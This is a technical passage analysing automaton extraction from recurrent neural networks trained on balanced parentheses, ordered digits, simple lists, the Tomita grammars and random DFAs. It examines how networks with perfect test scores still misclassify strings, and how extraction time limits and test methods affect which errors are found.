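Ghosh and Neider (2020), in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, examined a different parentheses network with a different method. Their tool, LEXR, describes the network with a formula of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences such as "a right bracket comes at some point" or "every symbol is a letter". The user selects a class of strings with a formula called the query. LEXR then searches for a short formula that describes which strings in that class the network accepts. It tests each candidate on random strings and stops when it finds no disagreement with the network.

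The network was an LSTM with three layers of ten units and over 99.9% accuracy on its test set. Its alphabet had only three symbols: a left bracket, a right bracket and one symbol for everything else. Ghosh and Neider put twelve queries to it. Several were sanity checks, and the network passed them:

- It accepted no string made only of left brackets.
- It accepted no string that starts with a right bracket, with or without other symbols in front of the bracket.
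- It accepted no string in which some left bracket has no right bracket anywhere after it.
- It accepted strings without any brackets.

These results are approximate. With Ghosh and Neider's settings, LEXR may stop after as few as 74 random strings, and it guarantees with 95% confidence that the formula is wrong on less than 5% of strings. That is reasonable evidence about strings that start with a right bracket, which are common, but almost no evidence about strings of only left brackets. Unless the sampling favours them, these strings are so rare that "the network accepts none of them" would meet the guarantee even if the network accepted every one. Two of the twelve queries match no string, so they could not have exposed an error either.

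For three queries, LEXR always ran out of time, and its formulas were right on only 54% of test strings on average. One of these queries covered strings in which every opening bracket has a closing bracket somewhere after it. This class includes all balanced strings, but also many unbalanced ones that a network can reject only by counting brackets. The string that the GRU of Weiss and colleagues wrongly accepts is also in this class. It starts with an opening bracket, and all nine of its opening brackets have closing brackets after them. A network with the GRU's error could have passed all the sanity checks.

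## Networks for ordered digits and for simple lists

For a language of ordered digits, L* proposed the correct automaton, which it could not do for balanced parentheses because no finite automaton recognizes that language. The search then found a string that the network classifies differently from this automaton. Weiss and colleagues describe this network, and another for simple lists, only in the supplement to the 2018 paper. The extended version leaves both out.

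Both networks have two layers with a hidden size of 100. Weiss and colleagues trained each on 20,000 strings and tested it on another 2,000. Half the strings in each set were valid. Both networks scored 100% on the training and test sets.

### The ordered-digits language

The digits network is an LSTM. Its alphabet has 31 symbols, the letters a to z and the digits 1 to 5. With A for any lower-case letter, this pattern describes its target language:

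`A*1(A|1)*2(A|2)*3(A|3)*4(A|4)*5(A|5)*`

A valid string has one or more 1s, then one or more 2s, and so on up to one or more 5s, with letters allowed anywhere. For example, `12345` and `a11b2c345z` are valid, but `1235` is not, because it has no 4.

The smallest DFA for this language has seven states: one for strings with no digit yet, one for each of the five digits when it is the last one read, and a dead state for strings with a digit out of place.

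### How L* reached the target in 9.5 seconds

This run is short enough to reconstruct by hand. The network rejects the empty string and every one-symbol string, so L*'s first hypothesis rejects every string. Weiss and colleagues supplied the valid string `12345` to refute it.

From that string, L* learns to distinguish the six stages of a valid string. It can't yet distinguish a string with a misplaced digit from an empty one, because no suffix in its table starts with a 1. So the second hypothesis returns to its start state after a misplaced digit, and it accepts `512345`. The search found this string after 8.18 seconds, and the network correctly rejects it. L* then adds a dead state for misplaced digits, which completes the seven-state DFA for the target. Weiss and colleagues report that L* proposed this DFA after 9.5 seconds in total.

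Every answer that L* had received by then was correct, because this hypothesis was the target itself and L*'s hypotheses always fit all the membership queries answered so far, as Weiss and colleagues note in the extended version. With seven states and 31 symbols, the table covered at least 7 × 31 = 217 different strings.

### The correct DFA, refuted

The search did not accept the DFA. It ran for another 85.4 seconds and returned `aca11`, which the network accepts. This string contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

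The hypothesis accepts exactly the strings in the target language, so the network is wrong wherever it disagrees with the hypothesis. This makes `aca11` the clearest demonstration in the 2018 paper that a network with a perfect test score can have learned the wrong language. A poor extraction might be to blame with the email network, but not here, since up to this point the extraction had produced exactly the DFA that the trainers had in mind.

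A shorter time limit would have hidden the error. For the networks trained on small random automata, Weiss and colleagues stopped each extraction after 30 seconds and took the last hypothesis as the result. With that limit, extraction from the digits network would have returned the target's own DFA, and most readers would have taken this as a sign that the network had learned the language.

If a DFA for the target is available, a more direct test is to give it to the search as a fixed hypothesis and leave out L*. Every counterexample is then a network error. Weiss and colleagues wanted to describe the network, so they let L* revise the hypothesis after `aca11`, and the later counterexamples are a mixture of network errors and mistakes in the hypothesis.

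### Letters followed by 11

The published table has fifteen counterexamples. Apart from `12345` and `512345`, they all consist of a few letters followed by 11, and none of them is valid. The network accepted five of them and rejected eight:

| Letters before 11 | Network accepts (error) | Network rejects (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | `hu11`, `ku11` |
| 3 | `aca11`, `blw11`, `pgl11` | `dnm11`, `bzm11`, `ebj11` |
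| 4 | `drxr11`, `elrs11` | `brdb11`, `reeg11`, `eipn11` |

The target treats all letters alike, but the network accepts `aca11` and rejects `dnm11`, which differ only in their letters. The first letter alone doesn't determine the result, since the network accepts `blw11` but rejects `bzm11`. The letter just before the 11 might determine it, since no letter in that position occurs in both an accepted string and a rejected one. But only two letters, m and u, occur there more than once, so this is weak evidence.

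After the long search for `aca11`, each remaining search took 0.5 to 5.7 seconds. Counterexamples to each new hypothesis were probably quick to find because L* had generalised from `aca11` to strings with other letters, only some of which the network accepts.

Weiss and colleagues do not explain in the supplement how they made the invalid training strings for this network. If they altered valid strings, as they did for the email addresses, strings like `aca11` were probably rare in the training set. Turning a valid string into `aca11` takes at least four edits, because the digits 2 to 5 must all be removed while the 1s stay in place.

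The network could hardly have failed the held-out check on uniformly drawn strings either. According to the supplement, the check used 1,000 strings at each of nine lengths from 4 to 28. On average, about two of these 9,000 strings would consist of letters followed by 11. The network could have got both wrong and still scored 99.98%, well above the required 99.9%.

### A network for lists without nesting

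The list network is a GRU with an alphabet of eight tokens: the two square brackets, the comma, and the five possible items S, 0, N, T and F. The target language is a simplified version of JSON lists. A valid string is either `[]` or one or more items in brackets, separated by single commas. Lists cannot be nested. For example, `[S]` and `[0,F]` are valid, but `[SS]` is not.

Six states are enough for a DFA: nothing read yet, just after the opening bracket, just after an item, just after a comma, list complete, and dead.

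Here L* never proposed the target, but it came close twice. Weiss and colleagues supplied `[]`, and the search found `[SS]`, which the network correctly rejects. After 3.8 seconds in total, L* proposed a DFA whose only fault was that it accepted lists with the last item missing, such as `[S,]`. The search refuted this DFA 7.12 seconds later with `[[,]`, which the network wrongly accepts. The next hypothesis treated the two tokens `[,` as if they were an item, so it accepted `[[,]` but also strings such as `[S,[,]`.

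### An error hidden in the hypothesis

The fault in the 3.8-second DFA is evidence of a network error that the published table leaves out. L*'s own table contained the suffix `]` because it had to account for `[]`. To represent the state just after an item, L*'s table also contained a prefix that ends there, such as `[S`, and the same prefix followed by a comma. So L* must have queried the network on `[S,]` or a similar string ending in a comma and a closing bracket.

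The hypothesis accepts that string. L* takes the hypothesis's label for it directly from the network's answer, so the network must have accepted it too. No valid list has a comma just before a closing bracket, so this is a network error whichever item the string contains.

The search could not have returned this string as a counterexample, because the hypothesis and the network both misclassify it. Weiss and colleagues call the DFA almost correct and say which strings it wrongly accepts, but they do not mention that the network must have accepted at least one of them. (The argument assumes that their program follows either of the two versions of L* described earlier.)

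### The eight false acceptances

Of the fourteen counterexamples in the published table, eight are network errors, and all eight are false acceptances:

| String | Search time (s) | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `[0,F` | 8.38 | closing bracket missing |
| `[N,F,S,0` | 10.04 | closing bracket missing |
| `[S,N,0,` | 9.43 | comma where the closing bracket should be |
| `[T,0,T,` | 28.06 | comma where the closing bracket should be |
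| `[S,,` | 8.61 | two commas in a row, closing bracket missing |
| `[[,]` | 7.12 | opening bracket used as an item, comma before the closing bracket |
| `[S,N,[,,,,` | 27.79 | opening bracket used as an item, four commas in a row, closing bracket missing |
| `[S,T,0,],` | 26.63 | closing bracket used as an item, comma at the end |

Seven of the eight do not end in a closing bracket, although every valid list does. The strings `[N,0,`, `[T,S,` and `[F,T,[` also lack the final bracket, but the network correctly rejects them. The search found two other strings that the network correctly rejects, `[SS]` and `[S,S,T,[]`.

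The list network seems to treat interchangeable symbols differently, as the digits network does with letters. After the network rejected `[N,0,`, L* proposed a hypothesis that accepts `[T,S,`. These two strings differ only in their items, so the hypothesis must have had different transitions for different items. L* makes such a distinction only if the network has given different labels to two strings that differ in a single item. The target gives any such pair the same label, so the network was wrong about one of them.

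Most of these errors are much closer to valid strings than `aca11` is. Adding a closing bracket to `[0,F` makes it valid, and all but `[S,N,[,,,,` are within two edits of a valid list. If Weiss and colleagues made the invalid lists by mutation, the training set should contain many with similar faults. It may contain few that are this short, though, because the training strings have up to 74 tokens and the errors have between 4 and 10.

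### Would random strings have found these errors?

Weiss and colleagues don't report running the random sampler on these two networks. It would probably have done better on them than on the networks for email addresses or parentheses.

Eight tokens give only 8⁴ = 4,096 strings of length 4, including three of the known errors: `[0,F`, `[S,,` and `[[,]`. A batch of 1,000 uniformly drawn strings of that length contains at least one of the three about 52% of the time. Any one of these strings would also have refuted the 3.8-second DFA, which rejects all three.

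The held-out check included such a batch. The check's 99.9% threshold allowed nine errors in 9,000 strings, so the list network may have misclassified a few strings in that batch and still qualified. The supplement does not give the network's exact score.

For the digits network, a batch of 1,000 strings of length 5 has about a 46% chance of containing a string of three letters followed by 11. The network accepts only some of these strings, so the sampler might have needed several batches, at this length or others. Its chances were still far better than on the email network.

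### What 118 and 441 states mean

After 400 seconds, the last hypothesis had 118 states for the digits network, whose target needs seven, and 441 for the list network, whose target needs six.

Weiss and colleagues stress that the network's behaviour justifies each of these states, so a DFA needs at least 118 states to match the digits network on every string and at least 441 to match the list network. These sizes alone would prove that neither network has learned its target, even if the published tables had contained no errors.

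The state counts are only lower bounds, because time ran out before any hypothesis passed an equivalence query. The smallest DFA for either network may be much larger, or may not exist. The supplement reports that the 118-state DFA agreed with the digits network on "99.9+%" of randomly sampled strings, and gives 100% for the list network. If "99.9+%" means less than 100%, some of the sampled strings were already counterexamples to the 118-state DFA.

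The number of states also doesn't measure how many errors a network makes, since a single misclassified string can add a long chain of states. L* treats every answer from the network as exact. It cannot store a description like "the target, apart from these few strings", even where that would be much shorter. In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues call such errors noise and leave recognising and overcoming them to future work.

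### Perfect agreement on the training set

Both final DFAs agreed with their network on every training string. The digits network had labelled all 20,000 of its training strings correctly, so the target's seven-state DFA agrees with it on those strings just as the 118-state DFA does. The training set therefore can't show which of the two describes the network better. Strings that the network mislabels, such as `aca11`, can show this, but the training set contained none.

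The test set has the same limitation. The network labelled all 2,000 test strings correctly, so the target's DFA also matches the network on them. Someone comparing the two DFAs on these 22,000 strings would have no reason to prefer the larger one, and would probably choose the smaller one because it is simpler.

The 441-state DFA's perfect agreement with the network on random strings is also weaker evidence of a match than it seems. Apart from `[]`, all valid lists have an odd number of tokens, and even at length 7 only about one uniform random string in 17,000 is valid. The network scored at least 99.9% on the held-out check to qualify, so it must reject nearly all random strings. A DFA that rejected every string would therefore agree with it almost as well.

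The 134-state DFA for the email network, by contrast, was hardly better than chance on its training set. The difference probably comes from how early each run found the network's first errors. In the digits run, L* had the complete target before the network's first wrong answer, so its later hypotheses could keep that structure and add exceptions. The list run had nearly all of the target's structure after 3.8 seconds. In the email run, the second string the search found was a false acceptance, so L* had to fit the network's errors before it had learned the structure of a valid address.

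## Networks trained on the Tomita grammars

In 2018, Weiss and colleagues trained seven networks on the Tomita grammars and reported no misclassified strings for any of them. In every case, L* proposed the target DFA and the search accepted it. But the printed score of one network implies that it made errors, and a later group found errors in six of seven similar networks with perfect scores.

### The seven languages

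Masaru Tomita introduced these languages in 1982, in a paper on constructing automata from examples. All seven use the alphabet {0, 1}. (A "grammar" here is simply a language.)

| Grammar | Valid strings | Accepted | Rejected | States in smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | `111` | `110` | 2 |
| 2 | `10` repeated any number of times | `1010` | `101` | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s with an odd run of 0s anywhere after it | `100` | `10` | 5 |
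| 4 | no `000` | `00100` | `1000` | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | `0110` | `011` | 4 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | `01` | `011` | 3 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any group may be empty) | `0101` | `1010` | 5 |

The Tomita grammars are a convenient test because their automata are so small that anyone can see whether an extraction is right. They also pose different problems to a network, since grammars 5 and 6 require it to keep a count over the whole string, while grammar 4 mostly depends on the last few symbols. Weiss and colleagues chose the grammars partly because several groups had already used them, which allowed new methods to be compared with old ones.

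### The networks of Weiss and colleagues

In 2018, Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU with a hidden size of 100 on each grammar. Six of the networks scored 100% on held-out data, and the network for grammar 6 scored 99.94%. Each extraction took less than 2 seconds.

In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues report times under 1 second, and the random sampler was enough to reach the right automata. Two symbols form only 62 non-empty strings of length five or less, so random draws soon hit the ones that refute a wrong hypothesis. Grammar 6 was again the difficult one, and a first attempt at training stopped at 78% validation accuracy. On uniformly random strings, a classifier that rejected everything would score about 67%.

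### About four errors in the 2018 network for grammar 6

The 2018 check could not contain 1,000 different strings at any of its three shortest lengths, because there are only 2 binary strings of length 1, 16 of length 4 and 128 of length 7. Without repeats, and with 1,000 strings at each of the other seven lengths, the set had at most 2 + 16 + 128 + 7 × 1,000 = 7,146 strings. A score of 99.94% on a set of that size means four errors, since three would round to 99.96% and five to 99.93%.

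The exact number of misclassified strings depends on how Weiss and colleagues drew the strings. If they allowed repeats and took 1,000 strings at every length, a score of 99.94% corresponds to six errors out of 10,000, and all six could be the same string of length 7. Neither rounding nor repeated draws can lower a perfect score to 99.94%, so the network misclassified at least one string, unless the figure is a misprint or comes from an earlier stage of training.

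The search accepted the target's own DFA, which labels that string correctly and so disagrees with the network. The answer "equivalent" was therefore wrong. This is an inference from the printed figures, and Weiss and colleagues don't discuss it. They could have found the counterexample without a search by comparing the DFA's labels with the network's on the check set they already had.

The network probably made its errors on long strings. The training set for grammar 6 had 3,511 strings, none longer than 20 symbols, while the check also included strings of length 22, 25 and 28. Since the search starts with short strings, it may well have finished without running the network on any of those lengths.

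As with the email addresses, the check was easy to pass for grammars 1 and 2. For grammar 1, the check set would contain about four valid strings (one, four, seven and probably ten 1s), so a network that rejected every string would have scored 99.94%. Only the training sets rule out such a network, and they are small, with 613 strings each, of which only 14 are valid for grammar 1 and 8 for grammar 2.

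### Tests guided by the hypothesis

In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Edi Muškardin and three co-authors proposed another way to answer equivalence queries. Muškardin's doctoral thesis, *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024), describes the experiments in detail. They used new networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, all of which scored 100% on their training and validation strings.

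The new method uses the current hypothesis to choose its tests. Each test string follows a known path to one of the hypothesis's states and then continues along a new path, and the program compares the network's labels with the hypothesis's. These tests keep returning to every state found so far, whereas uniform random strings mostly end in the states that are easiest to reach. In grammar 1, for example, a random string of ten symbols ends in the dead state 99.9% of the time. Each counterexample also adds states to the hypothesis, and further tests then continue from those states as well.

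Muškardin compared this method with the abstraction search, using the original program by Weiss and colleagues, and with random testing as proposed by Mayr and Yovine, using enough tests to give a statistical guarantee. Each extraction was given 500 seconds. The table shows the number of states in the final automaton, with the number of counterexamples in brackets. Muškardin repeated the experiments and printed one representative result for each.

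| Grammar | Target DFA | Abstraction search | Random tests | Guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 (1) | 25 (4) | 46 (11) |
| 2 | 3 | 3 (2) | 8 (3) | 44 (11) |
| 3 | 5 | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 3,945 (85) |
| 4 | 4 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| 5 | 4 | 5 (3) | 32 (6) | 4,953 (115) |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 (67) | 318 (6) | 15,084 (121) |
| 7 | 5 | 2 (1) | 5 (1) | 33 (7) |

The state counts from the guided tests prove errors in six of the seven networks, all except the one for grammar 4. Random tests alone prove errors in the networks for grammars 1, 2, 5 and 6.

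The abstraction search found errors in the network for grammar 6, although that network had a perfect test score. It found none in the 2018 network for that grammar, a network with an imperfect score.

Two other results of the abstraction search look odd. For grammar 7, it wrongly accepted an automaton with two states, although the target needs five and the other methods found at least five in the network. For grammar 5, the printed size is five states, one more than the target needs, which would prove an error in the network. But Muškardin writes that this method found network errors only for grammar 6, so the 5 may be a misprint for 4.

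As with the digits and list networks, the sizes don't show how many errors there are. In grammar 1, a single wrongly accepted string of 43 zeros would be enough to produce 46 states. Muškardin also notes that all seven networks were very accurate on strings within the length range of their training data, so many of the errors may involve longer strings, as in the 2018 network for grammar 6.

### How many tests it took on grammar 3

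Muškardin gives a round-by-round comparison for a network trained on grammar 3. Both methods reached the target's five-state DFA within two counterexamples. From then on, they needed very different numbers of tests to refute each hypothesis:

| Round | Random tests: states | Tests to refute | Guided tests: states | Tests to refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
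| 3 | 5 | 33,929 | 5 | 1,428 |
| 4 | 21 | 20,143 | 26 | 11 |
| 5 | 25 | 30,111 | 39 | 124 |
| 6 | 46 | none found | 257 | 12 |
| 7 | | | 291 | 4 |
| 8 | | | 316 | 9 |
| 9 | | | 346 | 13 |
| 10 | | | 431 | not given |

The counterexample in round 3 is certainly a network error, because the network classified it differently from the target's own DFA. The same was true of `aca11` for the digits network.

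In the table for all seven grammars, random testing stopped at five states on grammar 3, but here it went on to 46. The likely reason is the number of tests allowed. For the *t*-th equivalence query, the statistical guarantee requires

m_t = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + *t* · ln 2)

tests, where ε is the largest error rate to tolerate and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. For the parentheses experiments, Muškardin set ε to 0.001 and δ to 0.01. In round 3, that gives about 6,700 tests. The run above used 33,929, so it must have had stricter settings. With the looser ones, random testing would probably have accepted the target's DFA, and it would have kept its guarantee. One disagreement in about 34,000 strings is far below the tolerated one in 1,000.

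The gap in round 3 may not be due to guidance alone. For the parentheses networks, the random tests had 4 to 20 symbols, while two of the printed counterexamples from guided tests have 22. If the guided tests on grammar 3 were also longer, and the network's errors become more common with length, the guided tests would find errors sooner for that reason too. The later rounds are better evidence for the method. After the first error, guided tests needed between 4 and 124 attempts per counterexample, while random tests still needed over 20,000.

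### The strings that Muškardin prints

The thesis doesn't print any of the strings that the Tomita networks misclassified, so readers can't check them, but it includes counterexamples from networks for balanced parentheses. For those networks, Muškardin let the abstraction search and random testing each finish, then used guided tests to look for errors in the automata they had accepted.

Random testing had stopped after two counterexamples, `dnhugps)bch)` and `om(a(jvu))`. Guided tests refuted its automaton with these strings:

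| Counterexample | Tests |
|---|---|
| `((gzbmcjin()weu))` | 15 |
| `((qcss(sizx)uevu))` | 173 |
| `((u()tysjxu))` | 157 |
| `((isr(t)u))` | 354 |
| `(((wdwv)onvu))` | 234 |
| `((aao()kgkfk))` | 61 |

All six strings are balanced and have three levels of nesting. The accepted automaton handled only two levels, so it wrongly rejected them, while the network correctly accepted them. They show that random testing stopped too early, but they aren't errors of the network. A variant of the guided tests that mostly chooses symbols that change the state (brackets, in this language) needed only 1 to 14 tests.

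The abstraction search had also stopped after two counterexamples, `))` and `(())`, although the same program had reached depth 8 on the networks of Weiss and colleagues. Guided tests refuted the resulting automaton too, mostly with balanced strings nested three levels deep, such as `((ik()fa))`.

The clear exception is `a((j)))e)(((`, which is unbalanced. An automaton correct to depth 2 rejects it, so the network must have wrongly accepted it. The printed strings hardly support Muškardin's claim that the counterexamples in this comparison are often network errors.

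Muškardin also used the method in TAYSIR, a 2023 competition to extract simple models from networks that the organisers had trained. For one network, an automaton with 18 states had an error rate of 0.0002% on the organisers' hidden data, yet stronger tests found many counterexamples to it. Muškardin suspects that the network had failed to generalise from a regular target. Because participants did not know the target, they could not tell which counterexamples were network errors.

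### Newer results with lattice automata

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) reports perfect agreement on all seven grammars. The method extracts automata without queries, and their transitions can carry ranges of numbers instead of single symbols. It records the network's state vectors on a set of strings, arranges the strings in a tree, and merges nodes that have the same label and similar state vectors.

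The automata for the Tomita networks have 1, 2, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4 states, the sizes of the target DFAs without their dead states. Slimi and colleagues report that every automaton agreed with its network on 100% of strings, and that all the networks had 100% accuracy except the one for grammar 6, which had 99.89%. They also trained seven networks on versions of the languages with decimal numbers as input, and report 100% for both agreement and accuracy. These figures replace those in their workshop paper, after they corrected mistakes in the program and in the training of the networks.

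The accuracy and agreement figures for grammar 6 are hard to reconcile. If the automaton agreed with the network on every string, it would have to repeat the network's errors. But three states are too few to encode a few rare exceptions, and the correct three-state automaton makes no errors. Slimi and colleagues may have measured accuracy and agreement on different strings, but the paper doesn't specify the test strings for either.

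Their results therefore don't contradict Muškardin's. A method that only summarises recorded runs doesn't search for strings on which the automaton and the network differ. Perfect agreement on ordinary test strings is also expected if errors are as rare as in the grammar 3 network.

### Which grammars leave room for errors

Grammar 4 was the only one for which Muškardin found no error, which may be due to its training data. About 18% of all binary strings of length 22 are valid in grammar 4, compared with one in 2,300 in grammar 7 and one in 4.2 million in grammars 1 and 2. Unless the trainers take special care, the training data for those three grammars will contain few long valid strings. Grammars 3, 5 and 6 produced by far the largest automata, with thousands of states, perhaps because all three require the network to track whether a count is even, or its remainder after division by three,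 and one mistake can change the label of everything that follows. Neither explanation has been tested experimentally, and the thesis doesn't give the share of valid strings in its training sets.

There is no evidence of errors in the other six networks that Weiss and colleagues trained in 2018, but there is also little reason to think they have none. Muškardin's networks had the same number of layers and perfect scores too. The abstraction search accepted the target's DFA for at least three of them, those for grammars 1, 2 and 3, and guided tests then found errors in all three. The 2018 networks were larger and were trained on different data, so this result may not apply to them. Running guided tests on them with the target's DFA as a fixed hypothesis could settle the question, but only by finding an error.

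## Networks trained on randomly generated automata

The email, digits and list networks are individual examples, so they can't show how common such errors are. Estimating that requires a group of networks that weren't chosen for their mistakes. For the 2018 paper, Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks, each on a randomly generated language. All 54 classified their training sets perfectly, but the published figures imply that at least 22 misclassify some string.

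### 54 networks and a 30-second limit

The targets were random minimal DFAs of three kinds: five states with a three-letter alphabet, five states with a five-letter alphabet, and ten states with a three-letter alphabet. For each kind, Weiss and colleagues trained two-layer GRUs and LSTMs with hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 500, three networks per combination. They limited each extraction to 30 seconds.

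Every network also had to score at least 99.9% on the usual held-out check, which allows about eight errors in 8,000 strings. The supplement doesn't give individual scores, so "looks perfect" here means a perfect training score and a nearly perfect held-out score.

### 36 matches and 18 mismatches

In 36 of the 54 runs, the final extracted automaton accepted exactly the target language. Weiss and colleagues write that all 36 reached equivalence, but ten hit the time limit according to their listed times. In those ten, L* had proposed the target's DFA, and the search had either not finished checking it or had already refuted it.

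Of the other 18 runs, 16 ended with more states than the target needs, which proves an error in the network, as explained at the start. This holds even for the 11 of these runs that timed out, because more time could only have added states. The remaining two runs ended with fewer states than the target, which proves nothing about the network.

| Hidden size | Target's DFA accepted | Target's DFA proposed, then timeout | More states than target | Fewer states than target |
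|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 500 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

None of the largest networks produced an oversized DFA. They may have learned their targets better, but the extraction also made less progress on them in 30 seconds. For LSTMs with five-state targets and three letters, an average run took 2.9 seconds at size 50 and 11.8 seconds at size 500. As with the digits network, a 30-second limit could easily have kept the extraction from finding errors in the larger networks.

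Extra states are evidence of errors only in automata built by L*. Weiss and colleagues also ran Omlin and Giles's 1996 method on the same networks, which divides the state space into a grid by cutting every dimension in half. Within 50 seconds, it had produced incomplete automata with 359 to 4,598 states. Those sizes don't indicate errors, because the grid can separate state vectors that the network treats alike.

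### The two automata that were too small

One LSTM of size 100 was trained on a five-state DFA, but the search returned a DFA with two states. Weiss and colleagues report only the average agreement between DFA and network for the three networks in that group, about 93% on random strings. The other two extractions had found their targets and should have agreed almost perfectly with their networks. If so, the two-state DFA agreed with its network on roughly 80% of the random strings and about 73% of the training strings.

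This was a failure of the search. Testing ten random strings would have exposed it about 90% of the time. Weiss and colleagues suggest making more initial splits of the state space when sampling shows that an extracted automaton is too simple.

The other small DFA came from an LSTM of size 500 and had nine states, while its target had ten. By the same arithmetic, it also agreed with its network on only about 80% of random strings. This run timed out, so L* had probably not found the last state yet.

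### Errors in networks that matched their targets

Weiss and colleagues compared each final DFA with its network on 1,000 random strings at each of the lengths 10, 50, 100 and 1,000. Where the final DFA matches the target, each disagreement is also a network error.

The results come in 18 groups of three networks. In seven groups, all three extractions produced the target automaton, but in only one of those did the networks and their DFAs agree perfectly at every string length. An entry of 99.96% means that they agreed on 2,999 of 3,000 strings. Because the DFAs in the other six groups match the target, the disagreements show that each group contains at least one network with an error. Together with the 16 networks that yielded oversized DFAs, at least 22 of the 54 networks, or 41%, have errors.

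The networks in the seven groups misclassified 21 of 84,000 strings, or one in 4,000. Twenty of the 21 have at least 50 symbols, and the other, from the LSTMs of size 50 with ten-state targets, has 10. The training strings were probably much shorter than 50 symbols. For this experiment, the supplement describes the training data only for the GRUs with ten-state targets, and those strings had at most 26 symbols.

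In two of the six groups, no run timed out, and the search accepted the target's DFA even though the network differed from it, as had happened with the Tomita network for grammar 6. In both groups, the misclassified string was 1,000 symbols long.

### One state too many

Query learning extracted DFAs of 11, 11 and 155 states from the GRUs of size 50 trained on ten-state targets. Seven of the 16 oversized DFAs, including the two with 11 states, have exactly one extra state.

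The likely reason is that the GRUs with ten-state targets never saw a label for the empty string, which is the first string L* queries. The supplement lists their training strings as length 1 and up, while the training sets for the Tomita grammars start at length 0. The held-out check also omits the empty string.

A wrong answer on the empty string typically adds one state to the learned DFA. Suppose the target is "an even number of 0s", which needs two states, and the network's only error is rejecting the empty string. The DFA then needs a separate start state that rejects but has the same transitions as the "even" state. It never returns to that start state, so the error affects no other string.

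The size of the training sets supports this explanation. Each has 16,092 strings. There are 1,092 strings of one to six symbols over three letters, and the remaining 15,000 make exactly 1,000 for each of the 15 longer lengths on the list. It seems that the training set contained every string of one to six symbols, and the networks labelled all of them correctly. If so, any error must be on the empty string or on a string of at least seven symbols. Two different automata of this size usually disagree on some string much shorter than seven symbols, so the error is most likely on the empty string.

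If that is right, seven of the 22 networks may have no known error except on one string that hardly anyone would care about.

The other nine oversized DFAs need a different explanation. Eight come from the 18 networks with five-letter alphabets, and they have between 16 and 150 states where five states would be enough. The ninth is the 155-state DFA, the only one this oversized among the 36 networks with three-letter alphabets.

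The training sets' coverage of short strings may explain the difference. With at most 1,000 training strings per length, a set can include every string up to length 6 over a three-letter alphabet, but only up to length 4 over a five-letter alphabet. The supplement doesn't describe the training data for the five-letter networks, so this assumes that Weiss and colleagues built it the same way.

### 180 networks with richer training data

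In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues repeated the experiment with 180 new networks. They generated ten DFAs of each kind and trained six networks on each DFA, one for every combination of architecture and hidden size. The time limit was again 30 seconds.

Each network was trained on 5,000 strings with a label for every prefix, or about 250,000 labels in total, though many prefixes repeat. The sampling distribution favours transitions that keep many of the target's states reachable, so that the strings don't spend most of their length in a dead state.

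For networks with 500 units, the extracted DFAs averaged as many states as the target in five of six groups. In the sixth, they averaged 4.9 states instead of 5, so at least one run ended on a DFA that was too small. For five-state targets with three letters, every group averaged 5.0 states except the LSTMs of size 50, which averaged 10.8. The single extra states seen in the 2018 results are mostly absent from these groups, which would make sense if the empty prefix now had a label too.

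The smaller networks on the two harder kinds of target changed in opposite directions:

| Target | Network | 2018: states in each DFA | Extended: average states | Extended: network's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 5 letters | LSTM 50 | 68, 59, 115 | 19.9 | 0.99 |
| 5 states, 5 letters | LSTM 100 | 57, 5, 38 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 states, 5 letters | GRU 50 | 150, 93, 5 | 11.8 | 1.0 |
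| 5 states, 5 letters | GRU 100 | 5, 5, 16 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 states, 3 letters | LSTM 50 | 10, 10, 10 | 67.8 | 0.91 |
| 10 states, 3 letters | LSTM 100 | 10, 10, 11 | 23.4 | 0.99 |
| 10 states, 3 letters | GRU 50 | 11, 11, 155 | 76.2 | 0.94 |
| 10 states, 3 letters | GRU 100 | 11, 10, 11 | 23.3 | 1.0 |

The sizes fell sharply for the five-letter targets but rose for the ten-state targets. They rose partly because Weiss and colleagues no longer discarded networks with poor scores, and a network with an accuracy of 0.91 or 0.94 makes many errors.

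The GRUs of size 100 with ten-state targets are harder to dismiss. Their average test accuracy is printed as 1.0, and so is the agreement between the extracted DFAs and the networks at every length. Yet the DFAs average 23.3 states instead of ten, so at least one of these ten networks makes an error. Three other groups also combine a printed accuracy of 1.0 with an average above the target's size. (The figures have at most two decimals, so rounding could hide a few test errors.)

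The averages don't allow a count like the one for 2018. The ten GRUs needed 233 states in total, 133 more than their targets, but the extra states could all come from one network with 143 states or be spread across ten networks with about 23 each.

Weiss and colleagues used richer training data, but they also changed the random targets, the rule for stopping training, how networks were selected and the extra strings tried during extraction. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement on five-letter targets came from the data. For the ten-state targets, more labels per string were evidently not enough to make small networks reliable. Training the same architecture on the same DFAs with both kinds of data would isolate the effect of the data.

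The size of the extracted DFA at a timeout is a poor measure of progress. Weiss and colleagues show this with 40 networks that had clearly failed to learn ten-state targets over ten letters, with average accuracies of 74% to 79%. For the LSTMs of size 50, the average DFA grew from 116 states after 50 seconds to 810 after 1,000 seconds, but agreement with the networks on strings of length 10 rose only from 84% to 89%. L* spent most of the extraction time filling its table.

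### What happens without the safeguards

The extended version also includes an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what they contribute. Weiss and colleagues repeated the extraction on the same 180 networks, but reduced the first split of the state space from ten dimensions to one and dropped the 100 random strings that the program normally tries before accepting a hypothesis.

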